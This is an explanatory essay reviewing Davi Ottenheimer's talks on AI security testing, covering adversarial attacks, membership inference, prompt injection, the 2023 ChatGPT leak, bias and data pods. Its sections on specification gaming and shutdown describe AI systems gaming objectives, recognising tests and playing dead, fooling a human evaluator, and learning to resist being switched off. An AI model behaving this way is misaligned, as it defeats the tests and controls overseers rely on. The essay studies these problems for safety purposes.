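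His 2019 slides add the example of a Cylance antivirus product that used machine learning to recognise hostile files. Researchers got it to pass known malware as harmless, including WannaCry, the ransomware that spread worldwide in 2017. This is a much better example for security staff than the ostrich. Malware writers choose the files an antivirus program scans and can keep trying until one gets through, so here an attack's success rate is relevant to how the product will perform in use.

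### SegNet in Botswana

SegNet, a program from the University of Cambridge, labels each pixel of a road scene as road, sky, pedestrian and so on. Ottenheimer quotes its creators' statement that it "labels more than 90% of pixels correctly", then shows its output for a scene in Botswana, which he presents as wrong. Nobody had altered the picture, but it showed conditions unlike those in the program's training data. In his 2023 slides, Ottenheimer points to the colours.

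One picture can't establish an error rate for Botswana, and Ottenheimer gives no pixel count for it, but it does show that the British figure may not hold elsewhere. He also doesn't mention that a high score can hide a missed pedestrian. Road, sky and buildings fill most of a street scene, so a program can miss a pedestrian who covers 1 per cent of the pixels and still score 99 per cent.

Developers can address this failure by collecting pictures from Botswana, measuring the errors and training again. An attack needs a different remedy because the attacker will adapt to defeat the retrained system.

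### The six tests of 2023

In his 2023 RSA talk, *Pentesting AI*, Ottenheimer organises his material by the three aims of security, no longer by the three kinds of learning. The slides at flyingpenguin give two tests for each aim.

| Aim | Test | How it works | His examples | His numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Negative guidance | A questioner makes guesses and learns from the refusals | American help for France's nuclear programme from 1970 | None |
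| Confidentiality | Membership inference | An attacker works out whose records trained a model | Synthetic patient data | A match of about 80% |
| Availability | Resource exhaustion | A system's errors or side effects use up a shared service | A Cruise car blocking transit; watches calling 911; an app sending traffic through a small town | 21 minutes and 19 riders; 185 calls; 15,000 cars and 18 police officers |
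| Availability | Prediction inversion | A user asks for something broken or missing and gets it whole | Mug, button, fence, jigsaw puzzle | None |
| Integrity | Prompt injection | Text leads a chatbot to disregard its rules | Misinformation tests of ChatGPT and Bard | Failures in 100 of 100 tests and 96 of 100 |
| Integrity | Input manipulation | A change in the scene or signal causes a misclassification | Light projected in the street; SegNet; a farmer's hat | Over 90% of pixels correct, for SegNet |

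The term "negative guidance" comes from a way around American law, which barred officials from giving France nuclear secrets. They could still respond to French ideas in ways that showed which were wrong. A chatbot leaks information the same way if it refuses right guesses differently from wrong ones. Testers can check for that difference, but Ottenheimer's slides include no such test.

Membership inference is the most exact of the six. The attacker estimates the probability that record *x* helped to train model *Θ*, which *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) writes as P(*m* = 1 | *x*, *Θ*). Membership alone can reveal private information, for example if everyone in the training set had the same disease. Ottenheimer's diagram shows an attacker comparing known patients with synthetic records and getting a "Match (~80%)". He doesn't explain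 whether that means 80 per cent of guesses were right or the attacker found 80 per cent of the patients.

The difference can be large. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 people, of whom 10 were in the training data, and classifies both members and non-members correctly 80 per cent of the time. The attacker correctly flags 8 members and wrongly flags 198 non-members, so fewer than 4 per cent of the people flagged were in the data.

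Results also vary widely between models. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) reports median attack accuracy of 94 per cent against classifiers trained on shopping records with Google's service, 74 per cent against those trained with Amazon's, and over 70 per cent against classifiers trained on Texas hospital data. In *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (2018), which Ottenheimer cites, Truex, Liu and colleagues found that vulnerability depends on the data as well as the type of model.

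Some recent results are reassuring for synthetic patient records, which his diagram shows. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* reports attacks on two kinds of generator across four diseases. The attacks scored between 0.496 and 0.502, where guessing scores 0.5. The 2026 paper on clinical time series also concludes that models trained on moderate amounts of patient data preserve privacy. A stronger attack might still succeed, but a hospital should not expect to see the 80 per cent figure everywhere.

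### Which of them are attacks?

The examples of resource exhaustion are mostly accidents. Watches mistook ordinary activity for crashes and made 185 emergency calls between 13 and 22 January 2023. Cruise's cars also called 911 about passengers who didn't respond, which the company defended as erring on the side of caution. A watch that calls less readily will make fewer false calls but miss more people who need help. Choosing the threshold therefore requires knowing how many genuine emergencies the watches caught, as well as how many false calls they made.

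Ottenheimer is right that these incidents belong in a security assessment. If a device can tie up emergency dispatchers by accident, someone may learn to make it do so deliberately. The Cruise incident delayed 19 riders, and he links it to a potential 3,000. It shows that one stopped vehicle can block a route for many people who never chose to use that vehicle.

Prediction inversion is harder to defend as an availability test. Ottenheimer asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for broken objects such as a mug and got intact ones, although an image search easily finds photographs of broken mugs. The generator was running but returned the wrong picture, which is an integrity failure under his own broad use of "integrity". If not getting the requested picture counted as a loss of availability, so would every wrong answer from any system.

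The example is also out of date, because current image generators can draw a broken mug, though they still sometimes fail when asked to leave something out. The 2023 slides don't show how often the failure happened then. To measure that, a tester would need to repeat each request many times and count the failures, because image generators start from random noise and produce a different picture each time.

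Most of Ottenheimer's examples show jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a chatbot's rules. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an application passes to a language model, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. The chatbot figures come from misinformation tests, which mainly checked whether a chatbot would write false or hateful material on request, not whether it resisted prompt injection. ChatGPT's 100 failures out of 100 therefore show weak refusals. Bard promoted the requested narrative in 96 tests, and in 78 it did so without any disclaimer. Only a remark that testers could easily evade Bard's safeguards describes an attack on them.

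In 2018, Ottenheimer compared an 1899 telegram to a database attack in which text typed as a customer's name becomes a command. The telegram was meant to read "NO. PRICE TOO HIGH", but without the full stop it became "NO PRICE TOO HIGH", the opposite answer. Programmers can prevent the database attack by sending commands and data separately, but language models receive both as one stream of text, which is why prompt injection has been much harder to stop.

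Under input manipulation, he again includes both attacks and ordinary failures. Researchers attacked a classifier by projecting light to fool it. SegNet's trouble in Botswana was an ordinary failure, as was a 2012 case in which an imaging system showed an Afghan farmer's hat as purple in the dawn light. US forces took the farmer for a wanted man and were preparing an air strike on him. They called it off after an analyst who knew the real target's face, gait and build insisted that this was someone else.

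### NIST's categories and the state of defences

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that also sorts attacks first by the attacker's aims. It covers attacks on availability, integrity and privacy, and adds misuse for generative systems. Membership inference is an attack on privacy, and the projected light is what NIST calls evasion, an attack on integrity. The chatbot misinformation tests are closer to misuse, while NIST treats indirect prompt injection as a separate technique. The taxonomy does not cover the mug, watch and SegNet examples because they involve no adversary.

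NIST gives much attention to poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. None of Ottenheimer's six tests covers it, which is odd because he considers integrity the main unsolved problem. He could have used Tay as an example, at least to the extent that it learned from hostile users.

Defences remain partial in 2026. Retraining on altered images helps against attacks that developers anticipate, but the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates that the basic problem persists in a standard type of image network. Hiding a model's internals is not enough either. Papernot and colleagues got past some earlier defences by using a substitute model that lacked them. For chatbots and agents, developers combine training, filters and limits on what a model may do after reading untrusted text. The limits reduce the damage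 when training and filters fail.

### ChatGPT's leak of March 2023

Ottenheimer ended the attack examples in his 2023 talk with a recent failure at OpenAI. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that connected the company's servers to a store of temporary user data.

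The servers shared a pool of connections to that store. Each request went into one queue and its response came back through another. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, the response stayed behind, and the next request on that connection could receive it. This usually caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data was of the expected type, so the server accepted it and showed it to the wrong person. OpenAI had made a change at 1 a.m. that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

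The bug may also have exposed the payment-related information of 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in a nine-hour period. The details could include names, addresses and the last four digits of a card, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed the number of people whose data someone else actually saw was extremely low.

Ottenheimer's slides give much the same account of the queues, under the heading "Dirty Cache". But in flyingpenguin's *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation*, he also suggests that ChatGPT might be "generating history" and inserting it into people's accounts, which would make the failure one of integrity, not confidentiality. His only evidence is screenshots of unfamiliar chats, which OpenAI's explanation also accounts for. He returned to the idea the following year in flyingpenguin's *ChatGPT Generating Fake History and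 Leaking Passwords*, after another user found strange conversations in an account.

His underlying question doesn't depend on the theory. If a stranger's conversation appears under your name, how do you prove that you didn't write it? A genuine record in the wrong account can incriminate someone as easily as an invented one. OpenAI's fix included a check that stored data belongs to the user requesting it, and the company used its logs to identify the people affected. But OpenAI controls those logs, so a user who disputes a conversation still has to rely on the company's word.

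The language model played no part in the fault OpenAI described, so none of the six tests, applied to the model, would have found it. A conventional test that cancelled many requests and checked who received the answers might have found it.

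## Ethics, responsibility and the power to stop a machine

Ottenheimer wants security workers to judge what a learning system is for, as well as how it breaks. He was already making this case in August 2016 in *Great Disasters of Machine Learning*, which attacked a list of safety problems Google had published six weeks earlier.

### Google's five problems

*Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) uses a cleaning robot to illustrate most of the safety problems it lists. Ottenheimer calls the list Google's "ML Ethics" guide and relabels every item as a way to avoid cost.

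| Google's problem | Google's example | The cost, in Ottenheimer's label |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is faster | Negative side effect |
| Reward hacking | It covers a mess instead of cleaning it | False finish |
| Scalable oversight | It asks people for feedback too often | Feedback burden |
| Safe exploration | It puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Self harm |
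| Distributional shift | Habits from a factory floor prove unsafe in an office | Expensive training |

Beside the list he sets six "Imperative Categories Missing", a pun on Kant: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy.

Olah's blog post leaves these topics out, but the paper it announced includes them. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) list the same six topics in the same order, with a question for each, and write that research on them has "both urgency and great promise". They set the topics aside because their subject was accidents, meaning unintended harm from poor design, and a full survey of the other topics was beyond their scope. Ottenheimer probably took his list of omissions from the paper.

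The complaint about cost is mostly unfair. Amodei and colleagues want to prevent side effects because they harm other people, not because they are expensive for the robot's maker. "Expensive training" also misdescribes the fifth problem, which concerns systems operating in conditions unlike their training data. SegNet failed for this reason in Botswana, an example from the same talk.

Ottenheimer is right that solving all five problems would not make a system a good idea. For example, a face-recognition system can run without accidents and still help a government track dissidents.

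### Machines that take their goals literally

In his later talks, Ottenheimer returns to reward hacking under its other name, specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) defines this as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Ottenheimer took his examples from a public list of cases that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps.

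One is a pancake-making robot, which existed only in simulation. It learned to throw the pancake as high as possible, since that kept it off the ground for longest. Another is a "driving robot" that goes backwards to spare its bumpers. Ottenheimer shows it among slides about cars, but according to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's list, it was a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Its owner rewarded speed and penalised bumper contacts, roughly

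*r* = *v* − *kb*,

where *v* is speed, *b* the number of contacts and *k* the size of the penalty. The Roomba had no bumper sensors at the back. In reverse, *b* stayed at zero however often the machine hit the furniture.

The tic-tac-toe program comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students' programs played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that one program evolved to open with a move very far away. Its opponents expanded their stored board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

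Ottenheimer concludes that "Desire Becomes THE TEST". A tester should find out what people want from a machine and check for that, instead of trusting its score. This is good advice, but a test is also a written goal, so a system can game it too. In another case on Krakovna's list, a researcher deleted any digital organism that reproduced faster than its parent in a test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and play dead, then reproduced quickly outside it.

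He also stretches the idea too far. In 2019 he put the phrase about exhausting an opponent's memory on his slide about the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing's software was hand-written and did not optimize for a score.

Krakovna and colleagues expected the problem to grow, because a strong algorithm can find loopholes that a weak one misses. Having people judge the results doesn't always help. One simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, which fooled the human evaluator into thinking it had grasped the object.

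### Bias in risk scores and translation

Sometimes people can't agree on the goal. The best example in Ottenheimer's talks is COMPAS, a criminal risk score he criticised in 2016. ProPublica objected to its higher rate of false alarms among black defendants, while Northpointe, its developer, defended the score as equally reliable for black and white defendants.

Simple arithmetic shows why equal reliability doesn't bring equal false alarms. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *V* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *T* the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. The false-alarm rate among people who don't reoffend is then

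*F* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × *T*.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017. If *V* and *T* are equal for two groups but *p* differs, *F* must also differ.

In this example, two groups each have 1,000 people, and *V* and *T* are 60 per cent for both. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 500 people, of whom 300 reoffend and 200 don't, so the false-alarm rate is 200 out of the 500 who don't reoffend, or 40 per cent. In the second group, 400 people reoffend. The score flags 400 people, of whom 160 don't reoffend, so the false-alarm rate is 160 out of 600, or 27 per cent. These reoffending rates are close to those in ProPublica's data, which were about 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

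Testing can't settle which measure should be equal. A judge reading a score cares how reliable it is, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares about false alarms. The recorded rates are also disputable because they partly reflect whom the police arrest. The figures Ottenheimer quotes don't show that COMPAS did worse than judges working without it, evidence he would need to support his claim that machines repeat human mistakes faster.

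Ottenheimer's translation test from 2020 is easier to apply. The Turkish sentence "O bir mühendis" means that someone is an engineer, without specifying the person's sex. His slide showed a direct English translation with "she or he". He then translated the sentence through other languages and back into English, and it became "He is an engineer" every time.

His heading, "Turkish to Everything Fails", is too strong. Armenian, Azerbaijani, Basque and Swahili also don't specify the person's sex in such a sentence, so with those languages the mistake came only on the return to English. But the test takes little effort and anyone can repeat it. The results also suggest that the developer had fixed one popular translation route and left the others alone.

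### Who answers for the machine

In 2016 Ottenheimer proposed that every algorithm should have an "Algowner", someone who answers for it and limits it to suitable uses. He doesn't say who that is when several parties share the work. For example, with COMPAS, a company wrote the formula, a court system adopted it and a judge read the score. After Elaine Herzberg's death, prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. If no one accepts responsibility before a system goes into use, the blame may fall on the person closest to it when it fails.

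He also asked for "Augmentation not Authorimation" (the slides' spelling of "authoritomation"), meaning that the machine should assist a person's judgement, not replace it. Tesla and Uber could both have claimed to do this, since each relied on a human to supervise the car. Augmentation works better when the person has independent knowledge and is already using it. The analyst who stopped the air strike on the Afghan farmer could do so because he didn't depend on the imaging system.

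### Turning it off and resetting it

By 2020 Ottenheimer was asking of any AI product whether it is safe, whether it is moral, whether people can easily reverse its mistakes, and whether they can switch it off without loss. In his 2023 flyingpenguin slides, he turned the last two questions into baselines for every penetration test, "Turn it off" and "Reset it".

The slides support the demand for a reset with a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener feared that a machine might act too fast for people to intervene, and wrote that its makers had "better be quite sure" of its purpose. This is also a reason not to rely on a switch, because the machine may finish before anyone can react. To prevent that, people need to give it the right goal beforehand or make it slower.

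Cutting the power can be dangerous. A driverless car at 70 mph has to keep steering while it brakes, so its designers need to plan a safe way to stop. Even a justified shutdown can fail Ottenheimer's condition of "without loss". His own example of a power-off is Replika, a companion chatbot. When its maker removed erotic conversation in 2023, users who had grown attached to their chatbots were distressed.

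In 2018 Ottenheimer asked an audience how they would stop a fleet of more than 50,000 driverless vehicles from following orders to kill. A central switch would be the quickest way, but an attacker who took control of it could strand the whole fleet and any ambulances behind it. Giving each vehicle its own switch removes that danger but makes a fleet-wide stop much slower. Ottenheimer argues against centralisation elsewhere, but doesn't discuss this trade-off.

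A learning system may also resist being switched off. If it receives reward for finishing a task, shutdown ends that reward, so training can favour behaviour that keeps it running. Amodei and colleagues cited research on this "shutdown" issue as early as 2016. One proposal is to make the machine uncertain about what people want.

Suppose a machine estimates a 70 per cent chance that an action is worth +10 to the people it serves and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If a well-informed person can block the action when it would be harmful, the average rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the machine does better by not disabling its off switch. The benefit shrinks as the machine becomes more certain or the person's judgement gets worse. Ottenheimer raises a related issue when he asks whether a service is "happy to be offline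 to avoid harm" or "expects persistence". A tester should therefore check both whether a system has an off switch and what it does when someone tries to stop it.

### Three "whys" and the question of acceptability

The 2020 talk adds three questions for security teams:

- **Why over-centralise?** Ottenheimer objects to collecting everyone's data in one place. He argues that small datasets often go unused and that separating systems limits the damage when one fails.
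- **Why over-authorise?** People give simple labels more authority than they deserve. He prefers engineering rules that treat risk as a matter of degree, such as keeping it as low as reasonably practicable.
- **Why over-authenticate?** He worries that demands for "authenticity" erode liberty.

Ottenheimer's evidence doesn't fit the last question, because the smart speakers he describes did too little to authenticate people. They woke by accident up to 19 times a day, recorded for up to 43 seconds each time and could take commands from impostors.

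In 2023, Ottenheimer went further and demanded that testers judge whether an application is acceptable. He told Dark Reading that a secure server can still be running in an unacceptable way. According to SoS-VO's *Pen Testers Need to Hack AI, but Also Question Its Existence*, he also thought that an open letter calling for a halt to training more powerful AI systems was not an overreaction.

A penetration tester usually works for the system's owner and can recommend a shutdown but not order one. The tester also needs a standard to judge by. The risk rules from 2020 can be used to check whether an owner has done enough to reduce a danger, but they apply only if the system's purpose is worth some danger. Someone with public authority has to decide whether it is, and Ottenheimer uses history to argue that governments can make that decision.

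### Boilers and cotton gins

On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Ottenheimer credits the disaster with the state's 1907 boiler law and a national code, but the path was less direct. Another shoe-factory boiler exploded in Lynn in 1906, before the state acted, and engineers didn't publish the national code until the following decade.

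The example is still a good answer to people who say that safety law kills an industry, since steam power survived the inspectors. But the inspectors had an advantage that AI regulators lack. Engineers could calculate a safe pressure for a boiler's shell with a formula such as

*P* = *StE*/(*RF*),

where *S* is the strength of the metal, *t* its thickness, *E* the strength of the seam relative to the plate, *R* the radius and *F* a safety factor. The same formula worked for every boiler of that type. Nobody can calculate a safe limit for a chatbot in this way, so an AI law has to rely more on tests, reports and the power to withdraw a product.

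The cotton gin is a weaker example as Ottenheimer tells it. He says Catharine Greene invented it and Eli Whitney patented it because American women could not file patents. But the law had allowed women to apply since 1790, and Greene was a widow in 1793, so no husband controlled her property. She gave Whitney a place to work and supported him, and some accounts credit her with an important improvement. The claim that she invented the machine rests largely on much later accounts, including an 1870 pamphlet by the suffragist Matilda Joslyn Gage.

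The cotton gin does surprisingly well on Ottenheimer's four questions, failing only the moral one. A planter could stop it at any moment and go back to cleaning cotton by hand. But this was no protection, because the people who controlled the machine were the ones profiting from slavery and had no wish to stop it.

### What he takes from Hume and Wollstonecraft

Ottenheimer bases the moral part of his test on two eighteenth-century philosophers. From David Hume he takes the claim that reason serves the passions: people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but it can't make them want something. He infers that engineers should examine the desires behind a system before they admire its reasoning. This fits specification gaming well, but it doesn't help engineers judge which desires are good, and a machine can satisfy bad ones, as the cotton gin did for the planters.

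In his 2019 slides at flyingpenguin, Ottenheimer misuses Hume on learning from experience, citing him in support of requiring accurate extrapolation beyond the training data. Hume argued that no reasoning can guarantee such extrapolation, which is a better warning to engineers than the one on the slide.

Ottenheimer takes his standard for judging desires from Mary Wollstonecraft, who argued in 1792 that women seemed less capable because of a "false system of education". He aptly compares this education to biased training data. A society that denies people schooling can later cite their ignorance as proof that they didn't deserve it, and a model trained on the results will reproduce that conclusion. In 2018 he introduced a "Wollstonian Test" based on her work, and in 2020 he proposed measuring intelligence by "Rational Sympathy & Universal Benevolence", but he never explains how to score either.

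The two philosophers' ideas are also in tension. Wollstonecraft put great faith in reason, and Ottenheimer credits rationality with abolishing slavery in his slides, but another of his slides reads "Out With Lockean 'Reason'!"

Hume is more useful to Ottenheimer on consent. In 1748 Hume mocked the idea that a poor peasant who stays in a country he can't afford to leave has agreed to be governed. He compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into the sea. Ottenheimer argues that technology companies' users likewise haven't really agreed to the terms if they can't take their data elsewhere, and he wants to give them a way to leave.

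### Solid pods and what they can't undo

Ottenheimer's proposed solution is Solid, the web standard invented by Tim Berners-Lee. *How the Solid Protocol Restores Digital Agency* (2025), an essay he co-wrote that appeared on Schneier on Security, describes Solid's main idea as separating data from applications. Each person chooses where to keep their pod, or personal data store, and an identity service confirms who they are. When an application requests a particular record, the owner grants or refuses access, and the server enforces the decision. If the owner later withdraws access, the server rejects the application's next request.

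In his 2023 slides at flyingpenguin, Ottenheimer applies this to machine learning. In an ordinary system, a company copies people's records into a central store and keeps training on them even after those people change their minds. He calls the store a "graveyard of past consents". In his design, the training system draws only on pods whose owners currently allow it, so the next version of the model is trained without the data of anyone who has withdrawn. He calls this a "prediction system RESET".

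It doesn't reset the model that already exists. Training chooses parameters *θ* that make the total error

*L*(*x*₁, *θ*) + *L*(*x*₂, *θ*) + … + *L*(*x*ₙ, *θ*)

as small as possible. Withdrawing record *x*₂ from a pod leaves *θ* exactly as it was. To remove the record's influence completely, a company generally has to train again without it. It can reduce the work by splitting the data into, say, 20 parts and training a separate model on each, so that one withdrawal affects one model. The combined system may be less accurate, though, because each model has seen less data. Nor can a pod delete copies that a dishonest application has kept.

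Withdrawal can also damage the integrity that Ottenheimer wants to protect. If patients who had bad results from a treatment withdraw their records more often than others, the next medical model will make the treatment look better than it is.

Pods make more sense for an assistant that looks up a person's records when it needs them and doesn't train on them. Withdrawing access then takes effect at the next request, but it can't recall an email the assistant has already sent.

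### The proposal since 2025

Ottenheimer's recent writing concentrates on assistants and other AI agents. He and the security technologist Bruce Schneier published the fullest version in *Communications of the ACM* in March 2025. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* treats his two baselines, the "undo" button and the ability to restart a computer, as measures for integrity, the aim he cares about most. The article's four priorities are precise control over access, transparent ownership of data, common standards and stronger authentication, though five years earlier Ottenheimer had asked why companies "over-authenticate".

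A second article, Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025), divides integrity into four kinds. Input integrity concerns the data that enters a system, processing integrity concerns what the system does with that data, and storage integrity concerns whether the data stays correct. Contextual integrity means that information flows only in ways people would expect. A smart speaker that turns family conversations into advertising profiles violates it, even if every word is accurate.

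These categories are clearer than his earlier use of "integrity", but the proposed controls cover some better than others. A digital signature can prove which sensor sent a reading and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the reading was true. The 737 MAX would have responded the same way to a faulty sensor's reading if it had been signed.

Ottenheimer's employer, Inrupt, has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells a data wallet built on its Enterprise Solid Server, according to Biometric Update's *inrupt enters growing digital wallet market with pitch from www inventor*. Two Inrupt officers wrote the 2025 articles, as the company noted when it promoted the first one in *Data Integrity* (2025). Berners-Lee is its co-founder and chief technology officer. The Solid standard is open, and EDM Association's *One copy of the truth* (2026) lists its project lead at the Open Data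 Institute, so buyers don't have to choose Inrupt. The company's interest is a reason to ask for results from people who don't sell the product, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The articles don't contain such results. The second one says that the tools for building systems with integrity "already exist", but it also calls for sustained research into verifying integrity, enforcing it and recovering from breaches. Recovery is what Ottenheimer means by a reset. Neither article explains how to remove a person's data from a trained model.
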